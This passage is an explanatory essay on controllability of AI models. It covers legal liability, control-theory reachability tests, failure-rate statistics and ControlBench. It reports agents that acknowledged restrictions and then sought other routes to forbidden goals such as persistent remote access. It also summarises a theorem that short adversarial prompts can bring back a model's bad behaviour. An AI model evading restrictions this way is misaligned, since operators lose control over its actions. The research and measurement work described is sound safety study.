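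A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one that has already proved defective. This reasoning is even stronger for a hosted model, because every user gets answers from the same parameters. If the model's failure rate makes it defective, it is defective for every user, including those who never receive a harmful answer. The defect is then the model's tendency to give harmful answers, and a particular harmful answer is evidence of it.

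If the defect is a failure rate that is too high, the user will have difficulty proving that it caused the harm. Suppose a court decided that people may expect no more than one dangerous answer in 100,000, and the chatbot gave ten. Nine tenths of its dangerous answers would be due to the defect, but nobody could tell which ones. If it gave 1.5 in 100,000, only a third would be due to the defect. The directive helps the user by requiring courts to presume the causal link if the product is defective and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect. The developer may try to rebut this presumption.

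The user also has to find out the failure rate, which the developer may have measured but not disclosed. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer doesn't, the court must presume a defect. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely.

The developer has one more defence, which is to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was within the developer's control. Individual member states can limit this defence. Randomness alone wouldn't satisfy it, since testers who sampled 300,000 answers to typical questions about painkillers would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one of the dangerous ones. The defence is more likely to succeed if the model fails only in response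 to strange wording that nobody had thought of.

All this assumes that the directive covers the chatbot's answer. Its drafters excluded information, such as the content of an e-book, so a cookbook with a poisonous recipe would not be a defective product. The developer could argue that bad advice from a chatbot is information too. The user could reply that the chatbot composed the advice by running software, and that the drafters recognised that running software can cause damage. The directive's wording doesn't settle this. The case is easier if an agent deletes someone's family photographs, because the software does the damage without anyone believing what it wrote.

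### Who decides how a model uses personal data

In data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is the controller, and one that only follows the controller's instructions is a processor. A bank that uses a hosted model to answer its customers might seem to be the controller, with the developer as its processor. Several developers took this view when the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on the question in 2024, arguing that they have too little influence over how others use their models.

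The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, argues in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* that developers make overarching decisions about training data, architecture, safeguards and distribution, which determine in advance how a model will process data. Deployers of closed models may therefore lack meaningful control over some of the processing. A bank can decide that its chatbot should handle complaints, for example, but may not be able to find out or change what the model does with a customer's name. The ICO thinks developers and deployers will often be joint controllers, each responsible for different parts of the processing. Controllership depends on who makes these decisions in practice, even if a contract calls the developer a processor.

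This is guidance from a regulator, not a court ruling, and it doesn't depend on whether the model's outputs are random. A developer whose model always gave the same answer would have made the same overarching decisions.

### Output, design or risk

| Legal question | What the person must have done or controlled | Object of control |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI reproduce the lyrics? | Chosen the data and architecture, and run the system | Design and operation |
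| Is a prompter the author? | Determined the creative details | Output |
| Was OpenAI at fault for the false accusation? | Failed to take reasonable care | Risk |
| Is a manufacturer liable for a later defect? | Kept the power to change the software | Design and operation |
| Who is the data controller? | Decided why and how to process the data | Design and purpose |

Only authorship depends on control over the output itself. Under the directive, liability depends on risk as well as control over the software. A developer that can update its model is liable only if the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

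A developer has a stronger defence in court if it can show that it could not have foreseen a certain kind of failure, or that it took sensible precautions. Telling the court that its outputs are random helps little. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are not automatically responsible when machines go wrong, and that their legal responsibility depends on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took. The paper raises the concern that agents are making both foresight and precaution harder, because only developers know how their models fail and only users know how the models will be used. Putting the whole burden on one party would make it liable for things it neither knew about nor controlled.

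The Product Liability Directive partly spares injured people from having to work out who controlled what, by letting them claim the full amount from any manufacturer liable for the damage. If a company builds a defective model into its own health chatbot and a user suffers liver damage as a result, the user can sue either that company or the model's developer. Whichever of them pays can then try to recover some of the money from the other.

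## Controllability as control theory defines it

Control theory is the branch of mathematics used to design thermostats, autopilots and other devices that control machines. In control theory, a system's controllability depends on which states it can reach from its current state if someone chooses the inputs well, and whether it can reach the same states from any other starting state. This definition doesn't involve blame, reasons or contracts. For example, a car whose steering wheel has jammed straight can reach only places directly ahead or behind, however good the driver is.

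In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), from Apple, Pompeu Fabra University and Stanford, ask these questions about models that generate text or images. They argue that people who try to control such models usually assume, without checking, that the output they want is reachable, that it is reachable however the conversation began, and that the output they get matches the one they requested, which the paper calls calibration.

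### A conversation as a control system

Cheng and colleagues treat a conversation with a model as the system. Its state is the text that the conversation opens with and, after that, whatever the model has just produced. The inputs are the user's messages. A readout is a fixed rule that turns the model's output into the quantity the user cares about, such as its length in characters. After $t$ turns:

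$$x_t = \phi(x_{t-1}, \dots, x_0;\; u_{t-1}, \dots, u_0), \qquad y_t = h(x_t)$$

Here the $x$'s are states, the $u$'s are inputs, $\phi$ is the model together with its decoding settings, $h$ is the readout, and $y_t$ is the result.

In the paper's illustration, a user asks for a string of five characters. The model replies "A string", which has eight if we count the space. The user points this out and gets "Cake", then complains again and gets "Cakes". A length of five is therefore reachable from this opening in three turns. The reachable set contains all the results that some permitted inputs can bring about from a given opening:

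$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\, y \in \mathcal{Y} : \text{some inputs } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ lead to } y_t = y \,\}$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is the set of permitted inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible results. A system is controllable on a set of results if, after some number of turns, it can reach every result in the set from every opening.

Controllability in this sense only requires that suitable inputs exist. A harmful answer counts as reachable even if the only message that produces it is a nonsense string that nobody has thought of yet. Cheng and colleagues leave finding the right input to later work.

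### Why sampling needs a minimum probability

The definition works well for greedy decoding, where each input leads to one output. With sampling, it is almost trivially satisfied, because any text up to the length limit is reachable from any prompt unless top-k or top-p removes some tokens.

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem early, in *Taming AI Bots*. After users had led a popular chatbot to say things that readers found spooky or outrageous, they studied whether users could steer such a bot anywhere they liked. They treated sentences with the same meaning as one result, and concluded that a well-trained model can reach any meaning "albeit with small probability". They then introduced a stronger requirement, almost certain reachability, and argued that chatbots meet it under certain conditions. They described their work as a provisional first attempt. Cheng and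 colleagues think such theories often rest on impractical assumptions, and they rely on testing instead.

Their solution is to ignore any result with a probability below some small number $p$, which the tester chooses. This probability depends on both the tester's random choice of user messages and the model's random sampling of answers. If a model complies with one of 1,000 equally likely wordings of a dangerous request, harmful answers have a probability of 0.001, and a tester who sets $p$ at 0.01 will ignore them.

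Some readouts give a score on a continuous scale instead of a category. For example, a program might rate a text's formality from 0 to 1. The score doesn't need to be exact, so the tester divides the scale into a limited number of bins and accepts a small error.

### Control from most openings

Few models can reach every result from every opening, so Cheng and colleagues also define partial control. Let $\mu(y)$ be the share of openings from which the result $y$ is reachable with a probability of at least $p$. The α-controllable set contains the results that are reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the openings:

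$$\mathcal{C}_t^{\alpha} = \{\, y : \mu(y) \geq 1 - \alpha \,\}$$

They illustrate this with four openings, which are an empty prompt, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". The user can ask for a sentence of any length from 1 to 10. Suppose that lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the openings, and that the other lengths are reachable from fewer. It need not be the same three openings each time, so the details might look like this:

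| Opening | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 5 | Length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Hi" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Hello" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Hey" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of openings | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With α at 0.25, the α-controllable set contains lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8. With α at 0 it is empty, because no length is reachable from all four openings.

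The shares depend on how often each opening occurs. If 90% of users began with "Hi", a length of 3 would be unreachable in 90% of conversations, so it would no longer belong to the set.

### How many samples a test needs

Nobody can try every message, so Cheng and colleagues calculate how many random samples are enough. If a result has a probability of at least $p$, one sample misses it with a probability of at most $1-p$, and $m$ samples all miss it with a probability of at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ possible results, the chance of missing at least one such result is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below an accepted risk δ, the tester needs

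$$m \geq \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

Suppose a developer uses a readout with two results, safe and unsafe. It sets $p$ at 0.01 and δ at 0.05. Then $\log(0.025)/\log(0.99)$ is 367.04, so it needs 368 samples for one opening. (The logarithms can have any base if both have the same one. An example in the paper seems to mix them. It gives 2,204 samples for eight results with $p = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, where the formula gives 5,073.)

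The formula assumes nothing about the model, so it tends to overestimate the number of samples needed. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B, a small model made by Google, with ten levels of formality as the possible results. The formula gave 104 samples, but about 40 would have been enough.

A second theorem gives the number of openings. The tester picks $k$ openings at random, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps only the results that turned up for all of them. The number of openings must be at least

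$$k \geq \frac{\log(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

ε is the error the tester will tolerate from results that do not belong in the set, and $\delta_C$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With α at 0.1 and both ε and $\delta_C$ at 0.05, the formula gives 56.9, so the developer needs 57 openings. A result reachable from fewer than 90% of openings has less than a 0.9⁵⁷ chance (about one in 400) of appearing for all 57.

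The two risks add up, because a mistake about any one of the 57 openings can spoil the estimate. If $\delta_R$ is the risk accepted for each opening, the overall confidence is at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$. The developer therefore has to be much stricter about each opening than it would be if it tested only one:

| Risk accepted for each opening ($\delta_R$) | Samples for each opening | Samples in all | Overall confidence |
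|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 368 | 20,976 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 528 | 30,096 | 54% |
| 0.001 | 757 | 43,149 | 90% |

Doubling the number of samples raises the confidence from almost nothing to 90%. For a large developer, 43,000 short conversations are affordable.

The second theorem protects the tester only from including a result that too few openings can reach. Cheng and colleagues write that the opposite mistake, leaving out a result that enough openings can reach, cannot happen, which is true if α is zero but otherwise seems wrong. In the example with four openings, no length turns up for all four, so the method returns an empty set even though the correct answer for α = 0.25 contains four lengths. A result reachable from 99% of openings has only a 56% chance of being kept after 57 draws. The tester could avoid this by counting the share of openings for which each result turned up. As the method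 stands, a good test outcome is strong evidence that a model is controllable, but a bad one may be due to a single unusual opening.

### What the tests found

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have three or four billion parameters. In the main test, a user asked for a text with a certain formality, from 0% to 100%, and another program scored the answer. If the score differed from the request, the next message indicated whether the text was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. Conversations lasted up to five turns. Each test used 61 openings, with 204 conversations per opening, and the models decoded greedily.

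The main measure was coverage, the share of all possible results that is in the estimated controllable set. None of the models reached full coverage within five turns when the first message gave no examples. When it gave five examples, from "hey man how's it goin" (0%) to "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" (100%), Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached full coverage and SmolLM3-3B reached 57%.

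One turn with examples worked better than five turns of feedback without examples for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but worse for SmolLM3-3B. The models often overshot the target instead of converging on it, even though every correction included the exact scores.

Control was uneven across individual conversations. When asked for 25.65%, Qwen3-4B first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored about 12%. After one correction it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. When the request was for 96.31%, every attempt scored above 99%. After four corrections the model repeated its second attempt, "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once".

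The researchers also compared Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, giving them no examples. Larger models covered more of the formality range and came closer to the requested formality, but most of the gain in accuracy was among the smaller models. The largest still missed the target by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for a program that chose a formality at random.

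Three further tasks asked for an odd or an even number, a string of 1 to 10 characters, and a sentence with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters. For all four tasks, an appendix repeats the tests with sampling, at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives coverage with examples after five turns, first with greedy decoding and then with sampling:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
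|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 57% → 68% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Average word length | 18% → 51% | 7% → 9% | 61% → 64% |
| Number of characters | 40% → 40% | 50% → 50% | 80% → 80% |
| Odd or even number | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% |

Qwen3-4B did badly on word length partly because it produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". No model did well on every task, and a model's coverage on one task poorly predicted its coverage on another.

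The broad differences between tasks remained under sampling, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that sampling did not affect the main trends. But it raised coverage in six of the twelve cases and lowered it in none, while the answers became more scattered and matched the requests less well. Coverage alone is therefore not enough to measure control, because the developers of these models could raise it by making the outputs more random.

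SmolLM3-3B had the strangest results. With greedy decoding, it usually gave the kind of number the user wanted, odd or even, but its coverage was zero. Coverage would be zero if just one opening never led to an odd number and another never led to an even one. With sampling, every opening led to both kinds, and coverage rose to 100%.

### A coin that ignores its instructions

The problem with coverage is that it can be 100% even when nobody controls the result. Suppose someone calls for heads or tails before each toss of a coin. The request has no effect, and each side comes up half the time. Both results are therefore reachable from every opening, with a probability far above any sensible $p$, so coverage is 100%.

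Other coins help to show what is missing:

| Coin | Coverage | Tosses that match the request | Highest chance of heads anyone can bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does as asked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Does as asked nine times in ten | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Ignores the request | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always lands on tails | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The first four coins have the same coverage but differ greatly in how far anyone can control them. The share of tosses that match the request is more informative, but it is misleading for the coin that does the opposite, because someone who knows about this coin can get heads every time by asking for tails. Control is a matter of how much the result depends on the request, and the last column shows this best.

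Cheng and colleagues asked four image generators for pictures with specific levels of colour saturation, from 0% to 100%. Two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, resembled the coin whose result doesn't depend on its instructions. They produced every level of saturation, but the correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation obtained was below 0.1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The paper's main text describes saturation as not controllable, in the ordinary sense of the word, while a caption in the appendix follows the control theory definition and calls these two models "theoretically controllable".

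Calibration was better for the number of objects. The researchers asked for between 0 and 20 objects of 80 kinds on a white background. FLUX-s did best, with a correlation above 0.9, but its typical error was still about three and a half objects. When they asked for an object in a corner, the models tended to put it in the centre.

Poor calibration matters more when outputs are sampled. If an image generator always returned the same picture for the same request, a user could list the saturation each request produced and use the list to control saturation, even if the numbers in the requests bore no relation to it. With sampling, the list would be useless, because the same request can produce a different saturation the next time. Cheng and colleagues make a similar distinction. For a deterministic model, each result in the controllable set has an input that produces it, within the accepted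 error, whereas for a sampled model the result only belongs to a distribution.

The user can still keep tossing the coin until it shows heads, as people do when they generate twenty pictures and keep one. That gives control to whoever selects the output.

Cheng and colleagues' appendix contains a better remedy, although their experiments on sampled models don't use it. A tester can check which averages are reachable instead of which single results are. The coin that instructions don't affect lands heads 50% of the time, so only one average is reachable and the coin fails the test. The owner of the coin that lands as requested nine times in ten can choose between 90% heads and 10% heads, so that coin passes. This version of controllability is close to distribution-level control.

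For a sampled system, reachability shows control only if the tester also measures calibration or uses averages. Calibration requires the probabilities to change when the instructions change. This resembles the tracking condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed, which requires the probabilities to change when the reasons change. But control theory has no test for whether the instructions are good.

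### Reaching an output and avoiding one

A developer often cares most about preventing unwanted outputs. If users can make a model produce any output, including dangerous instructions, the model is highly controllable by its users but less controllable by its developer. Soatto and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2023, warning that an adversary could steer a chatbot into any state. They added that the chatbot's designer could shape the sampling process to keep it out of undesirable states, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles.

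The α-controllable set is the wrong tool for showing that a model avoids a harmful answer. Suppose the answer is reachable from one opening in four. It falls outside the α-controllable set for α = 0.25 because three quarters of the openings don't lead to it, but a user who starts with one that does can still get it. The developer has to show that the answer lies outside the reachable set of every opening.

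An unsafe answer that never appears in a test may still be possible, only rare. If 368 samples contain no unsafe answer, the developer can be at least 95% confident that unsafe answers to messages like those in the test have a probability below 1%. A rate just under 1% would be far too high for a large service, so its developer needs to estimate the rates of much rarer failures.

### What the guarantees cover

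Cheng and colleagues note that their guarantees hold only for the inputs, openings and readout that the tester chose. A bank might test its chatbot with polite questions about mortgages and find that it never gives a rude answer, but that result would not cover customers who open with an insult.

The readout can also be wrong. If the program meant to score formality actually scores how old-fashioned a text is, the test measures control over that instead of formality.

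The method needs many samples when several qualities matter at once. With ten levels each of formality, length and politeness, there are 1,000 combinations. If all of them are equally likely, $p$ can be at most 0.001, and a single opening takes 9,899 samples. In practice some qualities vary together, which reduces the number of combinations. Cheng and colleagues also recommend coarser readouts, such as safe and unsafe.

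The paper's experiments provide little evidence about how much control a developer has. The language models tested were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and model size clearly affected the results. The only inputs were messages, which is how users influence a model. A developer can also change the training, system instructions, filters and decoding settings. The framework can include these, because it defines an input as anything a user or designer adjusts to affect the output. One of the paper's examples is activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it runs.

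Testing the developer's own control would require varying what the developer can set and measuring how the outputs change across many users. For example, the input could be one of several system instructions, and the readout could be the percentage of dangerous requests that the model refuses. If the developer can produce any refusal rate from 90% to 99.9%, and can predict which instruction produces which rate, it controls the rate within that range. A second readout would have to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

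### Control as the power to stop a running agent

Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that AI safety requires "effective controllability", which they define more narrowly than control theory defines controllability. People must be able to stop, override, redirect or constrain a system while it is running, and the system must work normally when nobody intervenes. They argue that training can make good behaviour more likely, but that people also need a way to intervene when training isn't enough.

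This definition translates easily into control theory. The inputs are orders such as "stop", and the stopped state must be reachable from any point in a run, almost every time. The requirement that the agent otherwise work normally tests calibration. It rules out an agent that behaves like the coin, halting at random half the time regardless of its orders.

To test current agents, Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a collection of 900 risky tasks. The tasks include tampering with software that other people install and gaining lasting access to a computer without permission. Each is supposed to include a restriction that the agent should respect. They ran the tasks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model. The agents worked in isolated environments stocked with fake passwords. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read the record of each run and judged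 whether the agent had done something harmful.

The agent failed on 63% of the tasks. Adding safety-oriented skills from OpenClaw's public collection reduced the failure rate only to 58%, and a system that selects skills automatically reduced it only to 59%. On tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the failure rate was at least 90% in all three versions. Li and colleagues report that agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the forbidden goal.

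These numbers are worrying, but they don't measure what the definition describes, because the restrictions were part of the task prompt and nobody gave the agent an order during the run. One task asks the agent to add a key that gives permanent remote access to a computer. An agent that does so has failed to refuse a harmful request, but this doesn't show whether it would have stopped if told to.

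The tests also left out ordinary work, so an agent that refused everything would have had a perfect score despite failing the part of the definition about working normally. The comparison between the versions is uncertain because the agent without added safeguards had 15 minutes for each session and up to eight retries, while the others had 10 minutes and five retries. The shorter time may explain some of the small improvement. All the results come from one model in one agent program, with another model as the only judge.

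The experiment is therefore weak evidence for Li and colleagues' position, but their distinction is still useful for a sampled system. Telling a model to stop changes the probabilities of what it does next, so it may still carry on. If the surrounding program stops executing the model's commands, the run ends whatever the model samples. Li and colleagues propose a layer of software between the agent and its tools that would check each action, store earlier restrictions and be able to pause or end the run. They present this layer as a design goal and have not built it.

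Such a layer would give its operator a kind of output-level control, since it could prevent a particular action from taking effect. The operator would still need to recognise a harmful action in time, because ending the run doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

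## Control as a limit on how often bad outputs occur

A developer that can't choose each output may still be able to make bad outputs rare. In this sense, a developer controls a stated class of bad outputs, under stated conditions of use, if it can bring the rate at which they occur below a chosen limit and show that it has.

Suppose two models each give a dangerous answer to one medical question in 100,000. Before release, one developer tested its model on 500,000 typical questions and the other used only 50. The models are equally safe, but only the first developer can show that its rate is below, for example, one in 20,000, while the second achieved its low rate by luck.

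The developer has to say whether its limit applies to each output, each user or the whole service, because a failure that few users see can still happen every day. The developer also needs a limit on how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### How each means of influence changes the rate

Training shifts probability from bad outputs to better ones, but it can't reduce a token's probability to zero. To make a token with a probability of 1% as rare as one in a million, training has to lower its score by about 9.2 relative to other tokens' scores.

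Very rare outputs are also hard to train away. An answer with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100,000 responses sampled for reinforcement learning. If it doesn't appear, training can't penalise it directly, and the developer has to hope that training against more common bad answers makes it less likely too.

Instructions also shift probability, making compliance more likely but not certain. *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (Andrikopoulos, 2026) contrasts them with the settings of an ordinary computer, which either take effect or return an error. When two instructions conflict, no error appears and the outputs become more varied. The paper is an engineer's account of his own practice, not an experiment, but its point about instructions follows from how sampling works.

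Constrained decoding can reduce the probability of a bad output to zero, as Andrikopoulos also notes, but only if a formal rule can describe what to exclude. A bank could use such a rule to prevent its chatbot from writing any account number except the customer's own, but could not write one that excludes misleading advice.

A filter multiplies the rate by the share of bad outputs it misses:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{dangerous request}) \times P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{filter misses})$$

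Each probability is conditional on the earlier events having happened. If one request in 100 is dangerous, the model complies with one dangerous request in 1,000, and the filter misses one harmful answer in 100, then one output in ten million does harm. If dangerous requests become twice as common, harm becomes twice as common too, even though the model and the filter haven't changed.

### Small rates and large numbers

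If each output has a probability $p$ of being bad, the chance of at least one bad output in $n$ independent outputs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a rate of one in a million:

| Outputs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

If one output in a million fails on average, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a million outputs is only 63%, because some sets contain two or more and others contain none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. A failure rate of one in a million would then mean thousands of failures every day.

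### When the filter and the model fail together

A developer can estimate how often bad outputs get past the filter by testing the model and the filter separately and multiplying the results. The estimate is reliable only if the filter does as well on the model's own bad answers as it did on the harmful text in its test.

Suppose users send a million dangerous requests and the model complies with 1,000. The filter missed 1% of harmful answers in testing, so the developer expects ten to get through. But 900 of the 1,000 requests were in a language that is rare in the training data of both the model and the filter. If the filter misses half of the answers to those requests and 1% of the other 100, about 451 harmful answers reach users instead of the expected ten.

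Failures tend to cluster around particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in simple mathematics problems to get roughly 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the amount of water in the stated ratio was 1. The model then tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for. In another problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, and in a third, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35.

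The researchers had each model answer the same problem many times and took a majority vote. Voting removed occasional slips but not the mistakes the model made nearly every time, so the remaining failures were even more concentrated. This shows that rerunning a model is a poor way to check its answers, but not how often a separately trained filter would share the model's mistakes. A developer can find that out by collecting the model's actual bad answers and measuring what fraction the filter misses.

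### Can a model follow a specified distribution?

Some developers want an output to occur at a specific rate, not just below an upper limit. For example, a company that simulates survey respondents might want 30% of them to answer yes. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether a model can do this by asking Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

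The model could usually describe the distribution the prompt asked for, but it didn't sample accordingly. For five of the six common types of distribution in the test, it correctly stated the type and its parameters at least 90% of the time. Changing the temperature can't correct the coin flips, because it doesn't change which outcome is more likely, so heads would stay above 50% at any setting.

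Arabi and his colleagues therefore changed the model's probabilities by training it. For each prompt they sampled 64 answers and gave answer $i$, with outcome $x_i$, the reward

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the outcome's target probability, and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other 63 answers. If 43 of the 64 answers are heads, each of them gets a reward of 2 × (0.005 − 42/63), or about −1.32. Each of the 21 tails gets 2 × (0.995 − 20/63), or about 1.36. Training then makes heads rarer. Giving all 64 answers the same score for how well the group matched the target wouldn't work, because the training method subtracts the group's average from each reward, which would leave zero for every answer.

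After training, the probability of heads was 4.1%. To measure the error in general, the researchers used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. They subtracted the distance that even a perfect sampler would show after a limited number of draws. Training removed 79% of this excess error on most of the distributions used in training. The table shows the median error on five types of distribution that the model had never seen in training, and its scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and of following instructions (IFEval):

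| Method | Excess error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Training directly on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Training with the reward above | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new method removed 36% of the error on unfamiliar distributions without damaging the model's other abilities. Training the model instead on opinion surveys and draws from an urn removed at least 80% of the error on new examples of these tasks, but its MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

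Rare outcomes are the hardest to control. Arabi and colleagues also analysed a simpler reward that indicates only whether an outcome is too frequent or too rare. An outcome that should occur 0.1% of the time is usually missing from the other 63 answers, so it looks too rare whenever it occurs, and training pushes it up to about 1.1%. The full reward avoids this problem, though the trained model still produces heads eight times too often. The total variation error is only 0.036, but a developer trying to limit a dangerous output would care much more that it was eight times too common.

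All the trained models were small, and every task had a fixed list of possible outcomes. Untrained larger models did no better than the small one, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. A developer can move a model towards a stated distribution, but has to measure the result rather than rely on the model's own description of it.

### A 2023 theorem about rare behaviour

If training can't make a bad behaviour impossible, a user might find a prompt that makes it common again. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions such a prompt always exists. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

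$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The weight α of the bad component may be tiny but must not be zero. Every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good). The theorem assumes that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. It also assumes that one can tell the components apart, in the sense that each new sentence from the bad component gives, on average, more than a fixed amount β of evidence that it came from there. A prompt of the following length, in sentences, can then bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε:

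$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof builds the prompt from sentences typical of the bad component. Each one makes it more likely that the text comes from that component, so the model continues in the same manner. If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Training that makes α a thousand times smaller adds only 0.7 to this number.

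Wolf and his colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, which its developer had trained with human feedback. They trained a copy to behave badly, sampled sentences from it and used them to prompt the original. After about three sentences, the original also began to behave badly. A system instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

The assumptions are open to doubt. Any distribution can be split mathematically into two components, but saying that one of them stays bad after every possible prompt is a strong claim. The experiment used a separately trained model instead of isolating such a component. The theorem also covers only a model with fixed parameters and no filter that checks the output. Wolf and his colleagues accept that a limit on prompt length could help.

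They did consider a developer that samples several answers and returns the best one. Choosing from $n$ answers lengthens the required prompt by only $\log n/\beta$, which is again 0.7 of a sentence for 1,000 answers in the example. A later paper, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), calculates how much a model's average reward can rise for a given shift away from the original model, and reports that this technique comes close to the limit. The two results are compatible, because a model can be nearly as good as possible on average and still have a prompt that brings out its worst behaviour.

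The theorem therefore allows a limit on the failure rate for ordinary users, but if its assumptions hold, a developer can't promise that the same limit will hold against someone who can choose any prompt.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a developer samples $n$ outputs independently and none of them is bad. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this happening would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

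$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A limit of 1% therefore takes 300 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a million takes three million. Cheng and colleagues' sample sizes for reachable outputs follow from the same reasoning.

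A single failure doesn't make the test worthless, but it raises the limit:

| Failures | 95% upper limit | Limit after three million trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0 per million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6 per million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1 per million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.5 per million |

The developer must not keep repeating the test until it gets a clean result. A model that produces bad outputs at a rate of one in a million has a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without one. If the developer runs this test 14 times, the model has about a 50% chance of passing at least once.

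An upper limit on the rate of bad outputs is easier to get than an estimate of it. If ten of 10,000 sampled outputs are bad, the true rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes ten million samples.

Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers, who often sampled only five to ten outputs to get a sense of what a prompt produces. Ten good outputs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. One of the researchers had recruited her husband and a student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand. If all of those outputs were good, the highest compatible failure rate would fall to about 1%.

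Angell and colleagues show what small tests can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with writing a deceptive email to get people's banking details, without any tricks to get round the models' training. They first took one greedy answer per request and then sampled 10,000 at a temperature of 1. Another model judged which answers were harmful:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
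|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the right-hand column may be too high, because the judge's mistakes accumulate just as the models' do. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on their answers. Still, nobody can measure a failure rate much lower than the error rate of the person or system that identifies the failures.

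### Estimating failures too rare to see

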